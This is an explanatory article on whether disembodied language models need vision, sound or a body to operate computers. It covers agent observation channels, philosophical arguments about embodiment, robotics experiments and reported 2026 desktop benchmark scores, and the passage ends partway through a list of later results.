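# Do Language Models Without a Body Need Vision and Sound to Work on a Computer?

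## How a language model perceives and operates a computer

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. People use models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT to answer questions, draft documents and write software, and most current models also accept images. These models are disembodied in the sense that they have no physical body that senses and moves in the world. They can still do office work, because other software can pass them pictures of a desktop screen, or text about what the screen contains, and turn their replies into clicks, keystrokes and commands. A computer-use agent is a language model connected to a computer in this way, so that it can observe the machine, act on it and repeat until a task is done.

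A language model without a body can receive images and sound, so whether it needs a body is a separate question from whether it needs sight or hearing. The choice of interface is a third question, because a model that accepts images may still finish a particular job sooner by typing commands. Telling these questions apart requires knowing what passes between the model and the computer.

### The agent loop

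*Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes computer-use agents as working in a cycle of observing, reasoning and acting. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, an application sends the model the user's request and a list of available actions. The model replies with one or more of those actions in a fixed format, such as a left click 512 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 742 from the top. The application carries out the actions, usually inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer sealed off from the real one), and sends back the result. The model then picks its next action. The cycle ends when the model answers in ordinary text without requesting another action, or when it reaches a limit on the number of turns. Typed commands follow the same pattern. As OpenAI describes it, the model proposes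 a command, and a tool runs it and returns the output.

A language model observes and acts on a computer only through its scaffold, the software that supplies its observations, tools, memory and checks. Two agents with the same model but different scaffolds can therefore differ a good deal in what they are able to notice.

At each turn the model receives the user's instruction, some record of the earlier steps and a fresh observation. Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, write this as

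a<sub>t</sub> ∼ π( · | o<sub>t</sub>, i, h<sub>t</sub> )

Here a<sub>t</sub> is the action at step t, o<sub>t</sub> is the current observation, i is the instruction, h<sub>t</sub> is the history of past observations and actions, and π is the policy, which gives each possible action a probability. The right-hand side does not include the full state of the computer. The agent has to act on a partial view, because a screenshot may show only the window in front, while the state includes every running process.

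The model also has only a partial history of the screen. According to Anthropic, one screenshot takes up roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the small units in which models take in their input, so many agents keep only the latest images. The model can request several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a new screenshot. The application runs them in order and stops at the first failure, because if the click failed, the text would go wherever the cursor happened to be. Until the batch ends, the model's latest observation may be out of date.

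### Four ways to observe, and the actions that go with them

The most familiar channel is the screenshot, a still image of the screen. An agent that uses screenshots acts through the graphical interface (GUI), the windows, menus and buttons operated by pointer and keyboard. To click, it gives a point in pixels and the scaffold clicks there. It must first find where a described control lies on the screen, a task called screen localization or, often in papers, "grounding". Anthropic's toolset has 17 actions, including clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing and a zoom that returns part of the screen at full resolution for small print. Screenshots work with almost any program that has a window. But Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) point out in *Tactile* that a picture can show the word "Send" without revealing whether the word is on an enabled button, or what change would confirm that pressing it had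 worked.

Much of that missing information is available as text. Operating systems maintain an accessibility tree, which lists the buttons, fields and labels on screen with their roles and states. Screen readers use it to describe programs to blind people. Web browsers have a related structure called the DOM, the structured text from which they draw a web page. Playwright is a tool for controlling browsers, and its *Snapshots* documentation gives this example: `checkbox "Toggle Todo" [ref=e10]`. A model can ask for a click on `e10`, and the software works out the position. Some systems trigger a button's press action directly, without simulating a mouse.

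These lists can be incomplete or very long. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* names several kinds of content that often have no useful entry in the tree, including embedded video, remote desktops and interfaces that a program draws directly onto the page. In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the raw tree of a desktop could run to millions of tokens, so they filtered it down to the tag, name, text, position and size of each relevant element. Because the filtered tree kept each element's position, models that received only text could still click the mouse at specific coordinates.

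A third channel bypasses the display. Through a command-line interface (CLI), which controls the computer or a program by typed commands, an agent can list folders, read documents and run scripts, and it observes the printed output. This gives it access to the program state, meaning the files, databases and settings that hold the result of the work. Some commands are general and others are made for one purpose, such as the calendar command `create_event` that Sager and colleagues cite. It replaces a series of clicks, but someone has to write it first. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study agents that may change files only through a prepared set of such commands, which limits what the agents can do.

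Sound is the channel that agents most often lack. Li and Shi knew of no existing computer-use agent whose ordinary loop included it. They captured the computer's audio output through a virtual sound device, and their test environment also had a virtual microphone so that an agent could take part in a spoken exchange. Speaking is the natural way to answer speech in such a set-up, but an agent may equally well respond by filling in a form.

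### Moving an appointment

Suppose a user has a budget review in the calendar for Tuesday 8 December 2026, from 10 to 11 am, and asks an agent to move it to Thursday at 3 pm.

To move an appointment from Tuesday to Thursday, a screenshot agent starts with a picture of the calendar week. It finds the coloured block under Tuesday and double-clicks it at, say, (412, 318). The next screenshot shows a form. The agent clicks the date field, types the new date, does the same for the time, and clicks Save at (704, 590). Another screenshot shows whether the block is now under Thursday. A click that misses by a few pixels may open the neighbouring appointment instead, and the agent will notice only if it examines the next screenshot.

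An agent that uses the accessibility tree receives the calendar week as text. One line might be `button "Budget review, Tuesday 8 December, 10:00–11:00" [ref=e41]`. The agent clicks `e41` and receives a new list, with entries such as `textbox "Start time" [ref=e53]` and `button "Save" [ref=e60]`. It sets the field values directly and presses `e60`, without using pixel positions. The references are valid only until the page changes, so the agent has to read the list again after each new form opens. If the calendar draws the week as one large image, the tree may have no entry for the meeting.

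The remaining route is to edit the calendar file. Many programs can store or exchange appointments in the iCalendar format, which Desruisseaux (2009), in *RFC 5545*, specifies as plain text. The relevant lines of the file are

```
DTSTART:20261208T100000
DTEND:20261208T110000
```

and the agent replaces them with

```
DTSTART:20261210T150000
DTEND:20261210T160000
```

This takes one command and no image, but it requires knowledge that the calendar's own form would have supplied. A time that ends in the letter Z is in universal time, so an agent that writes `150000Z` for a user in New York has booked the meeting for ten in the morning. The agent must also move the end of the meeting along with the start. If the calendar is in an online service that offers no file to edit, this method fails, and the agent would need a command or programming interface from the service instead.

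All these routes require the agent to know the new time. But the instruction could be "move the budget review to the time Dana gives in her voice message", and Dana might say "Thursday at three" only in that recording.

| Channel | What reaches the model |
|---|---|
| Screenshot | A play button, Dana's name, the length of the recording |
| Accessibility tree | The same items as text, such as `button "Play message"` |
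| Command output | The name, size and date of an audio file |
| Sound | "Thursday at three" |

The agent can find the message in every case, and it can press Play. Without sound, pressing Play only moves the progress bar. The agent can still take every action needed to change the appointment, but it lacks one fact. Li and Shi illustrate their system with a very similar case. During an online meeting, a speaker moves a launch date to April 28th while the slide on display stays the same, so the model can get the new date only from the audio.

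Even here, a screenshot agent may manage without audio if the messaging program displays an automatic transcript under the recording, because the agent can read the transcript like any other text on the screen.

### Direct perception and conversion to text

An image or a recording can enter a model directly, if the model accepts that kind of input, or another program can turn it into text first.

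When language models handled only text, developers commonly converted images to text for them. Sager and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which one program detects the buttons and fields in a screenshot and another extracts the wording and type of each. Liu and colleagues still fall back on text recognition where the accessibility tree has gaps. For sound, Li and Shi run recordings through Whisper, a speech-recognition model, and give the transcript to an agent that accepts only images and text. The agent also writes a short note on whatever is new in each image, and the note stays in its record after the image is gone. Anthropic's current desktop toolset requires audio to be converted, because applications can return only text and images through it.

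A text-only model can therefore move Dana's meeting correctly if another program has transcribed her message. The complete system needed a part that processes sound, but that part did not have to be the language model, so whether "the agent" needed hearing depends on whether the term refers to the whole system or only the model. An agent with command-line access might start the transcription program itself.

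Converting sound and images to text can lose information. Li and Shi's transcriber handles speech but produces nothing useful from a notification chime or an error beep. A list of labels taken from a screenshot omits colour and layout unless the converter is designed to record them. If the transcriber writes "Tuesday" for "Thursday", a model that receives only the transcript cannot check it against the recording.

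### How researchers score a task

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare agents. In desktop benchmarks, a script usually inspects the program state after the agent has finished, regardless of the steps the agent took. Xie and colleagues, for example, wrote scripts that open the finished spreadsheet or check whether the browser has deleted a shop's cookies. For the budget review, a script could read the calendar entry and accept any of the methods described above.

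Binary success is the share of tasks completed in every checked respect. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed, which gives credit for unfinished tasks. Suppose that two agents attempt four tasks with ten equally weighted checkpoints each:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Binary success | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 25% | 80% |
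| Agent B | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 55% |

Agent A gets more of the work right, but Agent B finishes twice as many tasks. Which agent is better depends on whether someone will check and fix the result. A meeting scheduled for the right day but the wrong hour might pass most of its checkpoints, and people would still arrive at the wrong time.

The binary measure is mostly adequate for short tasks. But tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the research group XLANG Lab and collaborators, take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. On tasks that long, a pass-or-fail score gives the same zero to an agent that did nothing and one that missed a final check. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore adds an average of about 27 checkpoints per task, while keeping binary success as its main measure. Names for these measures vary between papers. Zhou and colleagues report a "full pass rate", and *LongHorizon-Harness*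 (2026), which describes a scaffold for long tasks, calls the two measures "binary accuracy" and "partial accuracy".

### A short history

Research on programs that follow written instructions by operating software is older than today's language models. Sager and colleagues cite work from 2009, and for more than a decade researchers relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial, error and reward. After the release of ChatGPT in 2022 they turned to general-purpose language models, at first mostly giving them text descriptions of the screen. In 2024 images became the most common form of observation. In April of that year Xie and colleagues published OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on a real desktop system, of which the best model completed about 12% and people about 72%. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer,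 one of the first commercial models to do so. The software developer Simon Willison noted at the time that the model could now take a screenshot and return the coordinates of points in it. According to the accompanying tool description, the model had no access to a terminal, the window for typed commands. By 2026 this separation between the graphical interface and the command line had largely gone. Anthropic's introductory example gives the model a command line and a text editor as well as the mouse, and OpenAI recommends that GPT-6 Astra write code that operates the interface and takes screenshots as it goes. Models that can use both code and the graphical interface use them in different proportions. On the tasks of *OSWorld 2.0*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its activity to code, files and programming interfaces, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 devoted about 37% to these and roughly the same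 share to the graphical interface.

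## Theoretical arguments about bodies, senses and information

Computer-use agents have no bodies and already do some office work. The general argument that such work does not require a body has four premises:

1. Much ordinary work passes wholly through a computer. The worker receives the task there, does it there and delivers the result there.
2. During such work, a remote employee perceives the job only through a screen and speakers, and acts only through a keyboard, a mouse and perhaps a microphone and camera.
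3. Developers can connect a language model to the same inputs and outputs.
4. A model with these connections can learn to use them about as well as the employee does.

If all four are true, a model without a body can do this work.

Several people have stated parts of the argument. In *The Rest Is Easy*, a personal blog post published before ChatGPT's release, pwhiddy (2022) argued that existing models could learn to use computers exactly as people do, perhaps only from a vast record of people using them. That covers premises 3 and 4. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, builds premises 2 and 3 into a definition of "powerful AI". Such a system has no physical embodiment but has "all the interfaces available to a human working virtually", including audio, video, mouse and keyboard. Amodei's definition assumes the skill in premise 4. Separately, he expects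 models to gain that skill because they have improved predictably as developers trained them with more computing power.

Premise 3 is the least controversial because the agent loop already does most of what it describes, though agents often lack sound.

### How much work the argument covers

Premise 1 fits some occupations far better than others. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic used a database of about 800 US occupations to estimate which work tasks AI could in theory do. Fortune (2026) reported that, by their estimates, AI could cover most tasks in business and finance, management, computing, mathematics, law and office administration. Euronews (2026) reported much lower estimates for grounds maintenance (3.9% of tasks), transport (12.1%) and construction (16.9%).

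These estimates concern tasks, so one job can include both tasks that AI could do and tasks that it couldn't. Anthropic gives the example of teaching, where AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom. The percentages are also only an indirect guide to premise 1, because they measure what AI could do, not how much work is done entirely through a computer. Still, anyone who objects that a language model cannot prune a tree is disputing premise 1, and the objection is correct, but the argument does not cover that kind of work.

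### The case for a body

Most of the philosophical objections are to premise 4. They start from the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad posed in 1990 and which asks how words or symbols become connected to the things they stand for. A program that knows "invoice" only through "bill", and "bill" only through "payment", has connected words only to other words. According to *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026), supporters of embodied cognition conclude from this that symbols lack meaning until the system that uses them interacts with the real world.

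In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave an engineering argument for situatedness and embodiment. Earlier mobile robots, such as Shakey in the late 1960s, sensed a scene, built an internal model of it and then used the model to plan. They were extremely slow, even in rooms that researchers had specially prepared. Brooks's own robots instead consulted their sensors continuously, on the principle that "the world is its own best model". He called this situatedness. Embodiment is a separate property, which means having a body that experiences the world directly, and Brooks thought it critical for two reasons. First, he argued that only a robot with a real body can prove that its design copes with the real world, because its designers can't assume away the difficult parts of perception. Second, he argued that without physical contact with the world, each of a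 system's symbols would lead only to further symbols, without end.

A computer-use agent is situated even though it has no body, because it keeps observing the actual screen as it works. Brooks's point about testing applies to a real desktop as it does to a real room, since slow pages, unexpected dialogs and missed clicks occur whether or not the designers planned for them. The claim that meaning requires a *physical* world needs a separate defence.

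Brooks also recounts that in 1948 Alan Turing considered a machine with television cameras, microphones and loudspeakers, judged the project impractical, and proposed to explore what a "brain" more or less without a body could do. Turing listed games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics, but had doubts about language learning because it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and locomotion. Language models have since learned languages from text alone, so intuitions about which abilities depend on a body deserve some caution.

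In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), an essay in The Gradient, Benjamin Spiegel rejects the idea that adding images and actions to language models will soon produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Spiegel defines AGI as able to handle problems in every domain, including physical ones such as repairing a car or untying a knot. Some people took an experiment with the board game Othello as evidence that language models learn models of the world. Researchers had trained a model on sequences of legal Othello moves and could then predict the position of the pieces from its internal states. Spiegel replies that Othello, unlike sweeping a floor, consists of symbols and can be played entirely with pen and paper.

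Most desktop work passes this pen-and-paper test. People kept calendars and ledgers on paper for centuries, and on a computer each is a string of symbols in a file. The essay's main argument therefore does not refute premise 4 for such work. But Spiegel also doubts that models learn the rules behind their data, and cites evidence that the Othello model relied on shortcuts, such as treating square B4 as empty if B4 did not appear before A4 in the list of moves. An agent that used similar shortcuts for spreadsheets might do well on familiar files but fail on an unusual one. This is a serious worry about premise 4, but a body would help only if embodied training fixed the problem, which Spiegel proposes but does not demonstrate.

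In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal also argue that AGI requires a body, and add that a body is the key to demonstrating AGI convincingly. This claim, too, is about general intelligence, and it could be true even if a program without a body can keep accounts.

A different objection, which concerns premise 2, is that the remote employee has only a screen and speakers but also draws on a lifetime in a body. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, point out that models process the word "hunger" without ever having needed food. When someone at a dinner party asks "Where is the salt?", people draw on a sense of where they are, what their hands can do and what the speaker wants. Kadambi and colleagues also describe a model that called a slightly rotated pattern of dots a constellation, though people easily recognise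 the pattern as a human figure. They expect better training to reduce such failures, but think models will still lack bodily experience, which they connect with empathy, social reasoning and safety.

The office equivalent of asking for the salt is the message "Do you have the March figures?" A good assistant attaches the figures instead of just replying "Yes". Anyone can check which an agent did without deciding whether it understood the question.

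### Replies from software

In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993) replied to Brooks that operating systems and databases are real environments too. An agent working in them has to plan with incomplete information and alternate between planning and acting. Etzioni's group at the University of Washington was developing such an agent, called a "softbot", for Unix. The paper is about where researchers should study intelligence, but it also supports premise 4 because it separates interacting with a world from moving through physical space.

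Ma and Narayanan turn that separation into an argument about intelligence itself. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, and grounding as the mechanism that gives symbols consistent meanings by tying them to things outside the symbols. They then list four capacities that together make an agent intelligent, and ask what each requires:

- Motivation requires a ranking of situations as better or worse. Prediction of symbols supplies no ranking, so it has to come from outside, but a person's goals or ratings can provide it.
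- Prediction requires neither grounding nor a body. Language models learned to predict text from text.
- Understanding of cause and effect requires an agent to act and observe what changes. The environment must have consistent rules, and software has them.
- Learning from experience requires a ranking and a method of improvement. Programs have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go in this way.

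Since none of the four requires a body, Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence does not either, although it does require grounding.

They acknowledge that the argument depends heavily on its definitions. A reader who counts feeling or physical intuition as part of intelligence will reject the list. They answer that physical intuition may need a body, but that an agent can achieve goals in a digital environment without it. They also concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first from embodiment, because a rich and consistent simulated world is so hard to create. This concession matters little for office work, because the desktop where that work takes place already exists and doesn't have to be simulated.

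Their thought experiment shows a different limit. They imagine an agent on a server that must earn a set sum of money in a fixed time. It looks for paid work online, sells small programs and compares what each method earns. A cooperative human transfers the money, completes identity checks and passes the tests that websites use to block bots. The human contributes no ideas, but the agent cannot finish without this help. Premise 1 therefore fails for those steps, however well the model perceives the screen.

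On a desktop, grounding can connect "Cell B7" to a spreadsheet cell and "Save" to a change on the disk that the agent can cause and then check. "The budget review" refers to both a calendar entry and a meeting of people in a room. The agent can access only the entry, which is all it needs to reschedule the meeting.

Brooks, Spiegel, and Kadambi and colleagues could therefore be right about understanding even if an agent completes the task, because moving a meeting does not show that the agent understands what a meeting is. Understanding should affect performance when the task concerns physical things. For example, an agent estimating repair costs for an insurer from photographs of a dented car would enter wrong figures if it had a poor grasp of how cars deform.

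### What happened when models received bodies

Anthropic has tested language models as robot operators, which makes a useful contrast with operating a desktop. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) connected models from several companies to simulations of pendulums, a robotic arm, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, and to a physical robot dog. In some tests the model chose forces or small movements directly. In others it wrote a controller program, trained a controller by trial and error, or gave instructions to a controller that other researchers had already trained.

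How well a model performed depended on how it was connected to the robot. Models that controlled the arm directly completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. Every model succeeded substantially more often when it supervised a pretrained controller. On the standard tasks, however, the controller did better alone than under any model's supervision, partly because some models overrode it too often. No model got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position through low-level control.

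Direct control was so hard partly because the models were slow. Controlling the legged robots in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, and models that answered without extended reasoning made between 0.2 and 0.4 a second. The researchers therefore paused the simulation while the model chose its next action. Most desktop tasks don't need such a pause, since a form stays open until someone clicks, but a live meeting continues while the model is choosing.

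Exact facts helped more than extra pictures. Depth maps made little difference for the robot arm. When Claude Mythos Preview could move a cursor over the camera image to get the object and distance at that point, its success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. For the walking robot, a text compass reading in degrees helped in every configuration the researchers tested.

Two related projects had similarly uneven results. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 completed four programming tasks with a robot dog, including connecting to its camera, in under ten minutes. A team of people helped by an earlier Claude model had needed 181 minutes. But Opus 4.7 could not control the dog precisely enough to push a beach ball back to the start. In Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, Claude Fable 5 reached the reference standard at least once on four of the five parts of a simulated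 drone task. The fifth part was building a three-dimensional model of an office from video, and errors in that model led Fable 5 to fly a real drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

The failures involve balance, timing and position in physical space, none of which matter for moving a calendar entry. In these tests, the models had skill with software first and used it to operate the body, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model must master a body before it can do computer work. The tests also barely change the limits of premise 1. Anthropic estimates that robots can do three quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, mostly in limited settings, but at a competitive cost for only 0.3% of them.

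### What a picture of the screen leaves out

A model may still need sight even if it doesn't need a body. Premise 2 describes what a human employee has, but a model can also have direct access to files and databases. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) argue in *StateAct* that this access should come first. In this Salesforce scaffold, the main agent works through code and hands visual steps to a separate screenshot agent.

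Their argument treats each channel as a function. Let s be the program state. A screenshot is o<sub>pix</sub> = f(s), where f is the process that draws the screen. A command that reads a file or database returns o<sub>state</sub> = g(s). The argument then runs as follows, with a spreadsheet as the example:

1. Different states can produce the same picture. In state s<sub>1</sub>, someone has typed the number 1,240 into cell B7. In state s<sub>2</sub>, the cell contains the formula `=SUM(B2:B6)`, which currently comes to 1,240. The grid looks the same, so f(s<sub>1</sub>) = f(s<sub>2</sub>).
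2. No way of reading the picture can recover the state in every case. It would have to return s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> from identical images. Better vision does not help, because the difference is not in the image.
3. Success depends on the state. Let G(s) be 1 if the task is complete and 0 if it is not. If the user wanted a total that updates itself, then G(s<sub>1</sub>) = 0 and G(s<sub>2</sub>) = 1. Any check that uses only the picture gives both the same verdict and is wrong about one of them.
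4. A query can separate the two. Reading B7 from the file returns a number in one case and a formula in the other.

Yang and colleagues add that small losses accumulate over hundreds of steps. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of misreading the screen at each step, independently of the other steps, and never corrects itself. The agent has about a 90% chance of completing 10 steps without a misreading, but only about a 13% chance of completing 200.

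The proof is sound, but it applies only to a single image. A screenshot agent can click on B7 to see its formula above the grid, or scroll to rows that were out of view. Yang and colleagues accept this but reply that the graphical route usually takes several steps. An agent that relies on sight can therefore reach content that a program will display on request, but it loses time and has to suspect that there is something to look for. Only content that no window displays is strictly out of its reach. The point about accumulation also combines misread numbers, which a better vision model will reduce, with formulas missing from the image, which no vision model can read.

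Queries are also selective, so an exact result helps an agent only if it queried the right thing. The Python command in the StateAct example returns the formula in B7, not the figure 1,240 that a person would see, and it returns nothing about a warning typed into B8.

### What a text description leaves out

The same reasoning can be used against text descriptions of a screen. Icon buttons without labels may all appear in an accessibility tree as `button`, even if one shows a printer and another a dustbin. Two slides with the same wording give the same list of words, even if the title runs across a photograph on one of them. A description without colours is the same whether or not the overdue invoices are in red. A sighted user could easily see these differences, but a model that receives only the description could not detect them, however well it reasons.

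The two losses are not quite symmetrical. The computer draws the picture from the program state, so the complete state, with the fonts and drawing software, contains everything in the picture. The red of the overdue invoices is a colour code in the spreadsheet file. An agent can even detect the badly placed title by arithmetic. If the title box ends 180 points from the top of the slide and the photograph beneath it begins at 150, they overlap by 30 points. But a text-only model cannot realistically judge a photograph from the millions of numbers that encode it. Yang and colleagues accept a similar limit to their own argument, and regard the drawn screen as the relevant observation for image editing, layout and the appearance of a chart. A remote desktop is harder still, because the program state is on another machine and only the picture reaches the agent.

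How much a model loses in practice when a description replaces an image depends on how well it can interpret images. In the robotics tests, Berman and colleagues replaced camera images with written descriptions by Gemini 3.1, the best of their models at answering questions about images. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, which suggests that they had extracted little precise spatial detail from the images. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse with them, and Gemini's own performance fell further. The tests used scenes for a robot rather than office software, but converting a screen to text should likewise help models with poor vision and remove some information that models with better vision could have used.

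Sound fits this scheme when it is recorded, because an agent that can transcribe a message can return to it later. But speech in a live call may never be saved to a file, and an agent that wasn't listening would then have nothing to query afterwards.

### Which tasks should need which channel

Yang and colleagues distinguish three types of task. In *state-addressable* tasks, code can reach everything that matters. *Hybrid* tasks are mostly like this but include a step that is unavoidably visual. *Render-only* tasks turn on appearance. They predict that access to program state helps with the first two types and gives no advantage on the third, and their scores on *OSWorld 2.0* roughly follow that pattern. Adding sound, labelled interfaces and remote programs to their scheme gives a fuller set of predictions:

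| Task | Example | What should suffice |
|---|---|---|
| State-addressable | Correct the formulas in forty spreadsheets | Commands |
| Well-labelled interface, no access to files | Fill in an online expense form | Accessibility tree or DOM |
| Hybrid | Enter amounts from photographed receipts in a ledger | Commands, with sight or text recognition for the receipts |
| Render-only | Tidy the layout of a poster | Images |
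| Program on a remote desktop | Update a customer record on another machine | Images, mouse and keyboard |
| Recorded speech | Follow instructions in a voice message | A transcript |
| Live speech | Note a change of date during a call | Sound or live captions |
| Sound without words | Respond to an error beep | Sound itself |

Experiments can test several predictions that follow from these arguments. Removing screenshots should hardly affect work on the forty spreadsheets but should ruin the poster, so the average effect on a benchmark will depend on how many tasks of each kind it contains. Access to program state should help more on long tasks than on short ones. As vision improves, that advantage should shrink, except where the screen does not show the relevant content. Adding images should help little if an agent already has complete and well-labelled text, and could hurt if its model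 reads images badly. An agent without sound should fail the spoken tasks however capable its model is, unless another program supplies the words as text.

None of these tasks should require a body. Showing otherwise would require finding desktop work that agents keep failing even with every relevant channel available, and evidence that training in a body removes the failure.

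## How much computer work agents now complete

By August 2026, a language model working from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard could complete 86% of the tasks on the best-known desktop benchmark. Those tasks take a person a couple of minutes each. In early September, the leading model completed about 42% of workflows that typically take a person more than an hour. Visual errors explain only part of the difference. Agents fail long tasks mostly because they forget a rule, miss a message or don't check their own work.

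### Short tasks

OSWorld-Verified is a revised version of OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark on which the best model at first completed about 12% of tasks. The median task takes a person about two minutes, and few tasks involve more than two applications. The human baseline is 72.4%. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75%, making it the first general-purpose model to beat that baseline, according to the website Future Humanism (2026).

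The benchmark's maintainers keep an official record of verified runs, which Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces. The best binary success on that record, for single models working through the graphical interface alone, rose as follows:

| Date of entry | Model | Binary success |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
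| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3, a model specialized for computer use | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

Progress on this test has slowed near the top. The developers' own figures, which R&D World (2026) collected in June, were 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 85.0% for Fable 5 and 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. Most entries on the official record come from a single run, so a gap of a point or two between models is weak evidence that one is better.

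None of the models in the table received an accessibility tree or had a separate channel for running code, though they could presumably open a terminal window with the mouse. Screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard are therefore enough to exceed the human baseline on tasks of this length. Of the systems on Yutori's list that scored above 40%, only AutoGLM, from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, received the tree. A later version of AutoGLM scored 48.0% without the tree, about the same as the earlier version's 47.3% with it.

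The Intelligence-Indeed Agent has the highest score, 90.2%. It could also act through code, but that may be only one reason for its lead, because the agent is a scaffold built around a model.

Even on short tasks, agents complete more when they are allowed more steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of tasks with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. An agent stopped after 15 steps may have understood the screen but run out of steps.

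### The design of OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 consists of 108 workflows, and the median one takes a person about 48 times as long as the median task in the original benchmark. One workflow is an expense claim. The agent has to read the company's reimbursement guide, fill in an old-fashioned web portal, and find the right amounts in messy receipts. It must match these to email confirmations and bank charges, and recover the employee's details from an earlier report. While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent should ask before submitting anything.

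To make such tasks repeatable, *OSWorld 2.0* uses 31 websites that the researchers built and hosted, including email, banking and team chat. Unlike live websites, which change their layout and block bots, these sites start every run in a known state, and a script can inspect them afterwards. Each task also comes with a history, in which dates, amounts and earlier messages agree across the files and accounts unless a contradiction is part of the task. Agents used 2.44 applications or services per task on average, compared with 1.35 in the original OSWorld.

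In ten of the workflows, emails or chat messages arrive during the work and change what the agent should do. Others leave out a fact that the agent needs and can get only by asking a simulated user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays this user and answers from a fixed set of facts about the task.

The benchmark contains a lot of visual work. The researchers tagged 45 tasks as requiring precision about shapes and positions, and 30 as involving substantial editing of images, video, audio or three-dimensional models. Research, education and creative production account for more than 40% of the tasks. An accounts department would have a different mix of tasks, so the overall score is a poor estimate of how well an agent would do there.

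About 90% of the tasks came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned the software from tutorials and documentation. A few more came from interviews with practitioners, which were expensive. Two people then worked through each task to confirm that it was solvable. This process makes the tasks more realistic than isolated exercises, but most are still an annotator's reconstruction of a job.

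### Scores since June 2026

In the first published runs, every model observed the desktop through screenshots and had up to 500 steps per task. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the tasks with a partial score of 54.8%, and cost about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per task and came within about five points of that partial score, but completed only 13.0% of the tasks. All the strong models made considerable progress, but most of it fell short of a usable result. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes most of Opus's advantage to turning partial progress into finished work.

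Scores on both measures rose quickly over the summer. Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Steel.dev lists both scores. For Claude Fable 5.1, the binary score comes from AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026) and the partial score from Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Binary success | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
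| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |

Fable 5.1's binary success is twice that of Opus 4.8, from about ten weeks earlier. Some of the increase may come from changes to the test. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic's report on Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, but its complaint is specific, and it means the last row is not strictly comparable with the others.

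OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the results at the end of the announcement, OpenAI labels both as partial scores on the subset of tasks that work without internet access. It gives no binary score, but Astra must have finished fewer than 72.6% of the tasks, and probably far fewer if it resembles the models in the table.

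The choice of subset seems to affect scores less than the choice between partial and binary scoring. Claude Opus 5 has a partial score of 70.2% on the offline subset in OpenAI's table and 70.6% on Yutori's list. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three points higher on the subset than in the earlier runs. Switching from partial to binary scoring lowers Sol's score by 35 points.

The times come from a simulation of delays. The agent's forty minutes is less than half the human median for the full benchmark, so it probably produces a draft faster than a person would. But someone then has to find which checkpoints it missed, and for an expense claim that could mean going through the receipts again.

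The models released in the autumn of 2026 improved on other tests of office work:

- Agents' Last Exam covers professional work in many steps. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.2 points higher, at less than a third of the cost, and 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2. If the earlier score is the baseline, GPT-6.2 Astra is at about 64.5% and Fable 5.2 at about 59%.
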